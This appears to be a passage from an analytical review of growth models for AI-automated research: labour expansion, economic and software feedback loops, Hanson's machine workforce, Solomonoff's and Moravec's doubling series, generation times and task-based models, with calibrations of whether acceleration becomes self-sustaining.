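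| 5 | 2,430 | 3,430 | 90% |
| 6 | 7,290 | 8,290 | 142% |
| 7 | 21,870 | 22,870 | 176% |
| 8 | 65,610 | 66,610 | 191% |

AI labour catches up with human labour when 10 × 3^t = 1,000, which gives t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Until year 5 the growth rate of total labour more than doubles every year. It then levels off towards 200%, the rate at which AI labour has grown throughout. The acceleration comes entirely from AI's rising share of total labour. If the supply of computing stopped growing in year 4, total labour would immediately stop growing too. The acceleration would therefore not count as self-sustaining under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, which requires progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs.

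Technology growth responds to the added copies with a delay. Suppose again that r = 0.3 and λ = 1, and that technology initially grows at 0.03 log points a year. Growth falls to 0.027 over the first two years because there are too few copies to offset the rising difficulty of research. It then rises to 0.037 in year 4, 0.11 in year 6 and 0.26 in year 8, and settles at 0.33, or 39% a year. In year 6 AI does 88% of the research, but technology is growing at only a third of its eventual rate. A laboratory at this stage could wrongly conclude that its copies achieve little, when it only needs to wait for growth to rise.

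The model leaves out wages and natural resources. It holds the number of people working at 1,000 whatever they earn, and assumes that the land, electricity and materials for chips never run short.

### When better technology pays for more researchers

Better technology raises output, some of the extra output buys computing, and the computing runs more AI researchers. We can add this loop to the model by assuming that spending on AI researchers is a constant share of output and that the cost of a research year falls at rate d for reasons outside the model. The number of AI researchers then grows at g_Y + d, where g_Y is the growth rate of output.

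Output grows faster than technology because a richer economy also invests in more capital. If κ is the share of output that goes to capital, and the human workforce is constant, standard growth theory gives g_Y = g_A / (1 − κ) in the long run. With κ at one third, each 1% of technology growth brings 1.5% growth in output. Once copies do nearly all the research, we can put these rates into g_A = r × g_R and solve:

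g_A = r d / (1 − r/(1 − κ))

The numerator is the growth rate without the loop, and dividing by the denominator adds the loop's effect. Let d, the contribution of cheaper hardware alone, be 0.26. If r is 0.3, the loop raises technology growth from 0.08 to 0.14 log points a year. If r is 0.6, the loop raises it from 0.16 to 1.56, almost a fivefold improvement every year. When r + κ reaches 1, the denominator is zero, so no constant growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

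Because A multiplies the output of the whole economy, the relevant r is the low economy-wide one. With r at 0.3, the threshold for an explosion is a κ of 0.7, so the loop falls well short when κ is one third. But κ rises when machines take over work in production, since machines are capital and the economy can build more of them.

Automating research tasks works in a similar way. Almeida and colleagues restate a formula by Jones in which the long-run growth of ideas equals population growth divided by (β − a), where a is the share of research tasks that machines do. The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.66, growth becomes infinite when machines do 66% of the tasks. If β is 3.1, growth stays finite even with full automation, because a can't exceed 1. With population growing at 1% a year, going from no automation to full automation would then raise the growth of ideas only from 0.32% to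 0.48% a year.

The economic loop can also be too slow to matter. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Jones and Tonetti in which output is just 4% above its old path after 20 years of automation, and 19% above it after 40. Tasks in the model complement one another, so the tasks people still do limit total output. After 20 years, a laboratory that received a fixed share of this economy's output could afford only 4% more copies than on the old path, which is less than falling costs might add in a month. AI companies avoid this limit for now because investors fund spending that grows much faster than the economy, but that spending can't rise forever as a share of total output.

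*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from a single technology to a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

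A two-sector example shows what strength means here. Suppose software that is 1% better eventually makes chips 0.5% better, and chips that are 1% better eventually make software 1.2% better. An initial 1% gain in software then leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total gain of 2.5%. If the first figure were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, each round would be 1.08 times the size of the one before, and the total would have no limit. The rounds grow only if the two effects multiply to more than 1. With many sectors, the effects form a matrix, and the equivalent condition is that its largest eigenvalue is above 1. Total output can be one of the entries, which is how the model includes money.

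Automation strengthens the links because it replaces people with machines, whose number, unlike that of people, responds to research spending. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the growth rate reaches infinity in that time. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so in practice the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

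The one-technology formula above helps explain why 5% could matter so much. In that formula, a few points of extra automation have a much larger effect when r + κ is close to 1 than when it is well below 1. The simulation's demanding assumption is that software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough, but this answers the bottleneck objection only for readers who already expect rapid automation.

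How likely each loop is to be strong enough remains a matter of judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that improvements in AI software could sustain acceleration by themselves, with the stock of computing fixed. The probability rises to about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. Forethought is thus more confident in the loops that add computing, although they probably run more slowly, since making more chips means building factories. The piece gives only qualitative reasons and relies on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so it is not independent support for the network model.

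### Hanson's machine workforce

The economist Robin Hanson modelled cheap machine workers a quarter of a century earlier, but he put them to work in the whole economy and not just in research. In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, let computer prices fall for outside reasons and let machines do any human job once they are cheap enough. Output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Its long-run growth rate is

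g_Y = (a + ℓn + md) / (1 − k − m)

where a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth, and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The letters ℓ, k and m measure how strongly output responds to labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, with technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, so that d is 0.35. Output then grows at 4.3% a year.

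When machines can do every job, labour behaves like computers. Its 0.25 moves from ℓ to m, raising m to 0.27, and growth jumps to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This tenfold rise in growth comes from replacing a workforce that grows at 1.5% a year with one that grows as fast as people want to buy it. General technology still improves by just 1% a year, so the rise requires no acceleration in research. The machine population grows at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which machine prices fall, a total of 0.80 log points a year, which means it more than doubles annually.

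Hanson also gives a reason why spending might lag behind falling prices. An investor could wait a year and buy the same computer for less, so to be worth buying now, it has to earn the interest rate plus the annual fall in its price. At 5% interest and with prices halving every two years, that is about 40% of the purchase price each year. This required return rises when prices fall faster.

Wages in this model equal what one more worker adds to output. While machines do few jobs, wages rise with the economy because cheap computers make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can do any job, no employer pays a person more than a machine costs, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. Wages could then fall below what a person needs to live on. People would depend on owning capital, and their incomes could rise quickly if they kept a constant share of it. If some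 jobs stay exclusively human because customers value being served by a person, wages keep rising with output. In Hanson's example, such jobs lengthen the economy's doubling time from 18 to 27 months.

Land and other fixed resources enter the model only indirectly. The three responses add up to 0.77, so doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises output by a factor of 1.7. Something else in the economy is therefore scarce, though it isn't specified in the model. The results depend heavily on how scarce it is. When Hanson raises the responses by 20%, to a total of 0.92, the economy doubles in less than six months instead of 18.

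A variant in which technology improves with production experience is even more sensitive to parameter values. Reducing the response to human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the variant's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 its growth accelerates without limit. In the main model, the reduction to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. Hanson preferred the main model because he wanted conservative estimates.

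Hanson's later work also assumes that the workforce can expand. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that human-level machine intelligence would likely trigger a change more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolutions. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers scan human brains in enough detail to run them as software. Each emulation, or em, needs almost nothing but hardware, so the number of workers can grow as fast as computing capital. Competition among copies pushes em wages down to near subsistence. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and many exist only for a single task. Hanson suggests that the em economy might double every month, which the economist Bryan Caplan called the "single craziest claim" in the book. That is 18 times as fast as the central case of his 2001 model, which could produce a monthly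 doubling only if almost nothing were in fixed supply.

Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, similarly conclude that machines that can make more machines would raise growth dramatically. They add that automating research may not do so by itself. They are less sure than Hanson that wages would fall, because that depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

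### AI and a shrinking human population

Almeida and colleagues doubt that explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by 30% a year or more, is imminent. They worry that human populations will stop growing and then shrink. They ask whether AI could sustain the flow of new ideas, and add it to the idea production function in three ways.

In the version where AI augments researchers, it helps them discard dead ends, and the exponent λ rises with the logarithm of AI technology. Growth goes to infinity if the number of researchers rises, collapses if it falls, and can be steady only if the number stays constant. This result depends heavily on the choice of formula, which sets no upper limit on λ, so doubling the researchers would eventually multiply progress by a thousand or a million.

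The version closest to the labour-expansion account has AI enlarge the research workforce. Research input is the number of researchers *multiplied* by the level of AI technology, so better AI has the same effect as more people. General technology also makes AI research more productive. In steady growth

β g = λ (g_AI + g_R) and θ g_AI = λ (g + g_R)

where g and g_AI are the growth rates of general and AI technology, and θ is the difficulty exponent for AI research. Almeida and colleagues take β = 3.1 from the US economy and θ = 0.4 from the semiconductor industry, and set λ at 0.8. If the number of researchers grows at 1% a year, general technology grows at 1.6% and AI technology at 5.2%. Without AI, the same equation gives 0.26% for general technology, so AI multiplies long-run growth by six even in this sceptical model.

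If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, both rates turn negative, at −1.6% and −5.2%. The equations only add ideas, so growth can't actually be negative and would instead sink towards zero. Growth explodes with a shrinking population only when ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Reversing the sign of θ is enough to make this possible.

Almeida and colleagues then use official projections in which US population growth falls from 0.5% to −1% a year over the century. Under these projections, the long-run growth rate of AI technology falls from about 3% to below zero. AI technology first grows very fast for around ten years, then slows towards the long-run rate. With other published parameters, this burst is smaller and lasts longer. They conclude that AI could produce explosive growth only briefly, while the system overshoots its long-run rate.

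When AI facilitates innovation by helping researchers combine existing knowledge, old ideas contribute more to new ones as AI technology catches up with general technology. In this case, the long-run growth rate of ideas starts near 15% a year and falls to about −3% as the population declines. Growth again overshoots early, but AI does not cause an explosion by itself.

The claim that explosive growth needs unlikely parameters is weaker than the simulations make it look. In the workforce version, growth is steady only if the product of the two returns to research, λ/β and λ/θ, is less than 1. The chosen values are 0.26 and 2, which give a product of 0.52. The record of chip density gave a return of about 5. Replacing only the 2 with 5 raises the product to 1.3, which means explosive growth. Chip density may be the wrong measure for AI technology, but it is not an unusual one.

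A larger reservation is that the number of researchers follows the human population in all three versions, and a laboratory can't buy more of them. Almeida and colleagues made this choice in January 2024, when they regarded AI that could replace human labour entirely as science fiction. Their models also leave out households and physical capital, so they can't be used to study wages or shortages of power and land. If AI copies count as researchers, the same steady-growth equations give a very different answer. General technology grows 1.6 times as fast as the number of researchers, so it would grow 30% a year if that number grew by only about 18% a year.

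## Growth models in which AI speeds up its own improvement

The idea that machines could improve machines is older than the growth models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines" and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Ord).

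Good's conclusion relies on the unstated premise that each machine improves on its predecessor by enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good requires, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, and add that a shortage of some other input could also stop the explosion.

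*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a simplified example to show what the premise requires. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers.

If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and 1.1 months. If this faster pattern continued indefinitely, progress would become infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

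### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff's model of 1985, which Ord retells, uses faster researchers instead of more of them. Suppose AI does the research that keeps computing speeds doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In this model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord takes this singularity, like the one in the network model of research sectors, as a sign that some factor outside the model must become dominant before then.

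Solomonoff assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, which is Romer's case in the idea production function (λ = 1 and β = 0). The chip record gives a more realistic value of β, if transistor density is treated as a stand-in for speed. If r is about 5 and λ is 1, β is 0.2, and each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%. The series then ends after 4.7 years instead of 4. So rising research difficulty, at least at its historical rate, barely changes Solomonoff's result. The more serious problem is that chips have to be manufactured, and factories can't be built a thousand times faster just because researchers think a thousand times faster.

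Hans Moravec, in papers of 1999 and 2003, found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speeds don't grow exponentially. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of thought to design, and the first takes two years. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The total grows without limit, but slowly. Ten generations take 5.9 years and a thousand take 15. If speed grows with the square of n, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. The dividing line between finite and infinite totals is only slightly above linear growth, at roughly n × log n × log log n and so on.

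### The loop at fixed computing

Recent models mostly replace faster chips with better software, which needs no factories. In symbols, Ord's product of computing and efficiency is L = CA, where L is AI labour, C is the computing that runs AI researchers and A is their efficiency. (In the previous section L stood for human researchers. Here people do none of the research.) Putting CA in place of R in the idea production function gives

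dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only when λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also makes the next proportional advance 2^β times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

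With λ at 0.6, a doubled workforce makes 1.52 times as much progress. The table shows what happens at three levels of difficulty.

| β | λ/β | 1+λ−β | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% less | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.7% less | 3.7 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% more | 8.3 years |

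The series reaches infinity after 2.7 years when β is 0.3 and after 7.5 years when β is 0.5. A self-sustaining acceleration can therefore be fairly gradual, since the tenth doubling still takes more than three months when β is 0.5. But the loop makes a large difference. If a fixed human workforce did the research instead, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β rather than the return to research, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for instance, the return is 2, so doubling cumulative research effort doubles technology twice. A reader who mistook the exponent for the return would expect only 1.3 doublings. The return alone also doesn't determine how quickly doubling times shrink. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, the return is still 2, but each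 doubling takes only 10% less time than the last.

Ord calls this process a labour explosion because no individual copy gets more intelligent. Efficiency gains instead let more copies run on the same chips. Copies become cheaper and more numerous, as in the labour-expansion account, because AI is improving AI, as in the recursive-speedup account. This can happen without new chips or money. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also try to make their successors more capable.

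Research productivity falls throughout a labour explosion, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A doubles the workforce but raises the growth rate by only 7%, so each researcher's contribution to growth drops by 46%. Labour grows exactly as fast as efficiency when C is fixed, and faster when C grows.

A loop too weak to explode can still greatly increase the effect of extra computing. If computing grows at a constant rate g_C and r is below 1, efficiency growth settles at

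g_A = r g_C / (1 − r)

whereas without the loop it would settle at r × g_C. With r at 0.8, the loop makes growth five times as fast. If cheaper hardware alone adds 0.26 log points of computing a year, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year with the loop and only 23% a year without it.

### Estimating the return to research

AI does not yet do all AI research, so estimates of r come from research done by people. Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved in several fields of machine learning and computer science with how fast research effort grew, using the number of researchers as a proxy. In image recognition, for example, the best systems of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing that systems in 2012 needed for the same results. Software therefore improved by about 78% a year on this measure, which puts r above 1 if research effort grew more slowly than that. Eth and Davidson conclude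 that, across the fields they examined, software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put r above 1.

A doubling of software here means any improvement, including a gain in capability, that raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes r the right quantity for judging the loop but harder to measure, because most of the historical data cover only efficiency.

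Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of r by supposing that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the current annual gain from software and hardware together, so progress could be fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take less than three months.

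These figures ignore crowding, which means setting λ to 1. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the slow case, instead of 35% longer, and 24% less time in the fast case, instead of 37% less. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that crowding would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth. They expect it to be milder for AI researchers than for people, because AI systems can share databases and be duplicated.

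The weak point in their method is the measure of research effort. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. If effort grew as fast as research and engineering staff across the sector, about 23% a year, r is 5.3. If it grew as fast as staff at the leading laboratories, 2.4-fold a year, r is 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute as research effort, and take both staff and compute to have roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. Counting only staff credits them with advances that may have depended on extra compute, so the estimates based on headcount are probably too high for a laboratory whose compute is fixed. The evidence therefore suggests that r could be near or above 1, but gives weaker support for the claim that it is above 1.

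In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) examine how far an explosion would go. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, solving their model many times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Ord notes that their approach can also include human researchers, with AI's share of the labour rising as AI becomes more efficient.

One of the parameters is how much software could improve before it reached its effective limits. To estimate this, they interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, and asked others to review the results. In a discussion of the work, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty about these limits is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

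That concession affects the size of an explosion much more than its length. If r is 3, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, software that can double ten times before reaching its limits improves a thousandfold in 80 days. If it can double forty times, it improves a trillionfold and takes only about a day longer.

### The time each cycle takes

In that example, the tenth doubling would take eleven hours, although training a new AI system can take months. The mismatch comes from using a differential equation, in which every gain immediately begins to produce further gains. In practice, researchers have to build, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the *generation time*, and argues that growth models have neglected it.

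Ord objects that a finite-time singularity is impossible if cycles never get shorter than some minimum. Only a finite number of cycles then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however quickly the gains grow. He proves that a singularity requires both that cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, and that the gains don't fade so quickly that their sum stays below some ceiling. Solomonoff's model meets both requirements because each cycle takes half as long as the last.

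Shrinking doubling times aren't enough to produce a singularity. Suppose a laboratory always needs six months to produce a new system, and its technology improves 2-fold in the first cycle, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to three weeks. If a continuous process produced this pattern, it would reach a singularity after one year. With a fixed cycle it never does, though the technology would have doubled 255 times after four years.

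So growth can still be fast without a singularity. A minimum generation time matters more in practice for its effect on ordinary proportional gains. If each cycle improves technology by 50%, and automation cuts the cycle from a year to a month, annual growth rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold. Once the cycle reaches its minimum length, growth stops accelerating and continues at the new rate until the technology nears a ceiling. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth rates would rise for a period, followed by fast exponential growth and then a plateau.

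The lowest possible generation time depends on what the loop improves. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, to months for better pretraining methods, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, which would keep the generation time falling. They don't suggest that this could go on forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

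Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how fast the effect of an AI improvement can grow when research cycles have a fixed length. He divides the boost that better AI gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder (λ/β in the L = CA loop). When this ratio is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. More money, staff or computing can speed up progress without changing the ratio, but they can't multiply the effect by more than this ratio in each cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

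Burtsev also shows why looking at laboratories one at a time may be misleading. Suppose that each gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and, because rivals learn from each other, another 0.4 times as large at the other. Successive gains would shrink at either laboratory alone, but across the two, each gain leads to further gains totalling 1.1 times its size, so the gains keep growing.

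### When capability feeds the loop

The L = CA loop starts only once AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop that can operate while people still do much of it. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models raise research effort, and greater effort produces better algorithms. With training compute held fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining if the following product is above 1:

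return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In the L = CA loop, doubling efficiency doubles research labour, so the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. When capability feeds the loop, the two responses have to be estimated from data.

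For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues take the value of 1 described above. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Models trained with twice as much computing score about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, where capability is the exponential of the score, this is an elasticity of 6.5. (A different scale would change the two responses in opposite directions and leave their product the same.)

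They have almost no evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. One more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if adopting the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

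The observed response appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work. Engineers Anthropic surveyed for its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point.

Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency, which raises capability by 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort doubles, and with a return of 1 this eventually doubles efficiency again. If each point raises effort by only 9%, effort and then efficiency rise by about 48%, and each further turn of the loop adds less. The total effect, in log points, is still about 2.3 times the original gain, so a loop of this strength would add substantially to progress but could not sustain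 an acceleration.

### How much weight the calibration can bear

The 9% figure may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they point out that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of inputs, a 9% gain in its productivity raises total research effort by only about 3%. The 9% figure also combines a survey about one model with the index score of another.

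But the response could now be above the threshold even if the average over 16 points is below it. If the whole fourfold gain from AI came in the last eight points, the recent response would average 19% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year and use a threefold rate. With the rest of the calibration unchanged, 2.5-fold progress would raise the threshold to about 18% per point. Tenfold progress would lower it to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is currently too weak therefore depends on which published estimate is used.

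The calculation depends on several assumptions. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and uses the record of mostly human research to predict what AI research will achieve. It infers the return to research from steady growth, which an acceleration would by definition disrupt. It also leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from more capable AI pays for more computing.

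The assumption that better algorithms can replace training compute may be the most fragile. Gundlach and others have found that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then keep finding better algorithms without improving its models. But they add that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected ever more compute, and that if compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale.

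A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, overall efficiency would at most double. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

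Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless find that the loop is getting stronger. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These results suggest that AI contributes more than it did, but none measures how much research effort rises with each point of capability. Lines of code are an especially rough measure, since an engineer with an AI assistant can easily write more code for the same result.

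In a note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They name the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their caution seems right, because reasonable changes to the inputs move the threshold a long way. The gap between 9% and 15% is some evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about how close the loop is to becoming self-sustaining.

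## When more copies can and cannot replace better researchers

All the models up to this point put research labour into the idea production function as a single number. That number is really a product. If n copies each do the work of q human researchers, research labour is n × q, and

dA/dt = δ (n q)^λ A^(1−β)

Running ten times as many copies multiplies nq by ten, and so does making each copy ten times as productive. Two laboratories that started out identical and took these different routes would have the same technology in every later year. An economist with perfect records of A and R could estimate every parameter in the equation and still not know whether R grew because the laboratory ran more copies or better ones.

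We therefore can't use the standard equation to decide between the labour-expansion and recursive-speedup accounts. They differ in substance only if having better researchers makes some research possible that having more researchers does not, or vice versa.

### Number, speed and judgement

Suppose a laboratory can have ten ordinary copies of an AI researcher, one copy that runs ten times as fast, or one copy that runs at normal speed but has much better judgement.

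Ten copies can match one copy that runs ten times as fast when the work splits into separate jobs, but not when each step depends on the one before. If a proof has 30 such dependent steps, and each takes a normal-speed copy a day, ten copies still need 30 days, while the fast copy needs three.

The fast copy also escapes crowding. Making every researcher v times as fast simply fits v years of work into each calendar year, so progress rises v-fold whatever λ is:

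dA/dt = v δ n^λ A^(1−β)

With λ at 0.5, ten times as many copies give 3.2 times the progress, while running the same copies ten times faster gives ten times the progress. The second figure assumes that everything else in the laboratory speeds up too. Copies that spend most of the day waiting for experiments gain much less from running faster.

Judgement matters most when tests are expensive. Suppose a laboratory can afford 20 tests a month, and one in 20 of the ideas it could test would work. A researcher who picks ideas at random finds one good idea a month on average, while one whose picks work a quarter of the time finds five. Ten copies of the random picker can propose ten times as many ideas, but with the same 20 tests they still find an average of one a month.

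When checking is cheap, copies can replace judgement. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, n attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. It takes about 3/p attempts to reach a 95% chance. That is 300 attempts if p is 1%, three million if p is one in a million, and no number is enough if p is zero. (Copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes, so in practice they would need more.)

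In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that for coding problems with automatic tests and for formal proofs, 100,000 to a million times as much inference could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times as much inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. They excluded tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Epoch AI likewise finds that extra inference is an efficient substitute for training only on tasks the model can solve at all.

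The standard equation treats the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable. In Tadepalli's example, this means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If each student does 1% as much as Radford, 101 students would be enough. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Assuming a lower percentage, such as 0.01%, only raises the number to 10,001 and doesn't address the possibility that some of the work is too hard for any of the students.

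### Research as a collection of tasks

A task-based model can represent work that some researchers can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones built one in which machines take over more and more of the whole economy's tasks. Tadepalli applies it to AI research, replacing capital with inference compute.

People can do every research task in this model, and AI can do a share α of them, which is Tadepalli's measure of capability. There are L human researchers. The AI workforce is X = νZ, where Z is a fixed stock of inference compute and ν is efficiency, the amount of work one unit of compute does on a task AI can do. The tasks complement one another, so the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1 and neglected tasks hold back the total. If AI does all the tasks it can and people do the rest, research output is

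R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Two limits explain most of how this formula behaves. Output can't exceed the total workforce, L + X. It also can't exceed L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is what the laboratory would produce if AI work were unlimited and people still had to do the remaining tasks.

When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/L. The table shows the results for a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. If there are too few AI copies to staff all the tasks AI can do, people help with those tasks and output is L + X.

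| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce of 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,640 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 10,990 | 55,250 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 101,000 | 10 million |

If AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as many copies only doubles research output. If a laboratory has just 1,000 AI workers, teaching them to do 99% of the tasks instead of 50% adds nothing, because the same workforce has to spread over more tasks. Increasing both, from 1,000 workers who can do half the tasks to 100,000 who can do 99%, raises output 50-fold.

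If the students can do half of the tasks, any number of them could at most quadruple what Radford achieves alone, and they would achieve nothing without someone to do the other half.

### Two conditions for acceleration at fixed computing

Tadepalli then lets AI research increase both the size of the AI workforce and the range of tasks it can do. As technology A improves, efficiency ν grows in proportion to A^η, and the human-only share of tasks, 1−α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The limit set by human-only tasks therefore grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the AI workforce grows in proportion to A^η.

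Research output eventually follows whichever grows more slowly. If m is the smaller of the two powers, R grows like A^m, and putting this into the idea production function gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λm−β). Growth speeds up only if λm is greater than β, which means that both of these have to hold:

efficiency return = λη/β > 1

capability return = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return is the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It matches the λ/β condition for Ord's labour explosion, where efficiency measures technology, so η is 1. The capability return is measured in doublings of the limit set by human-only tasks.

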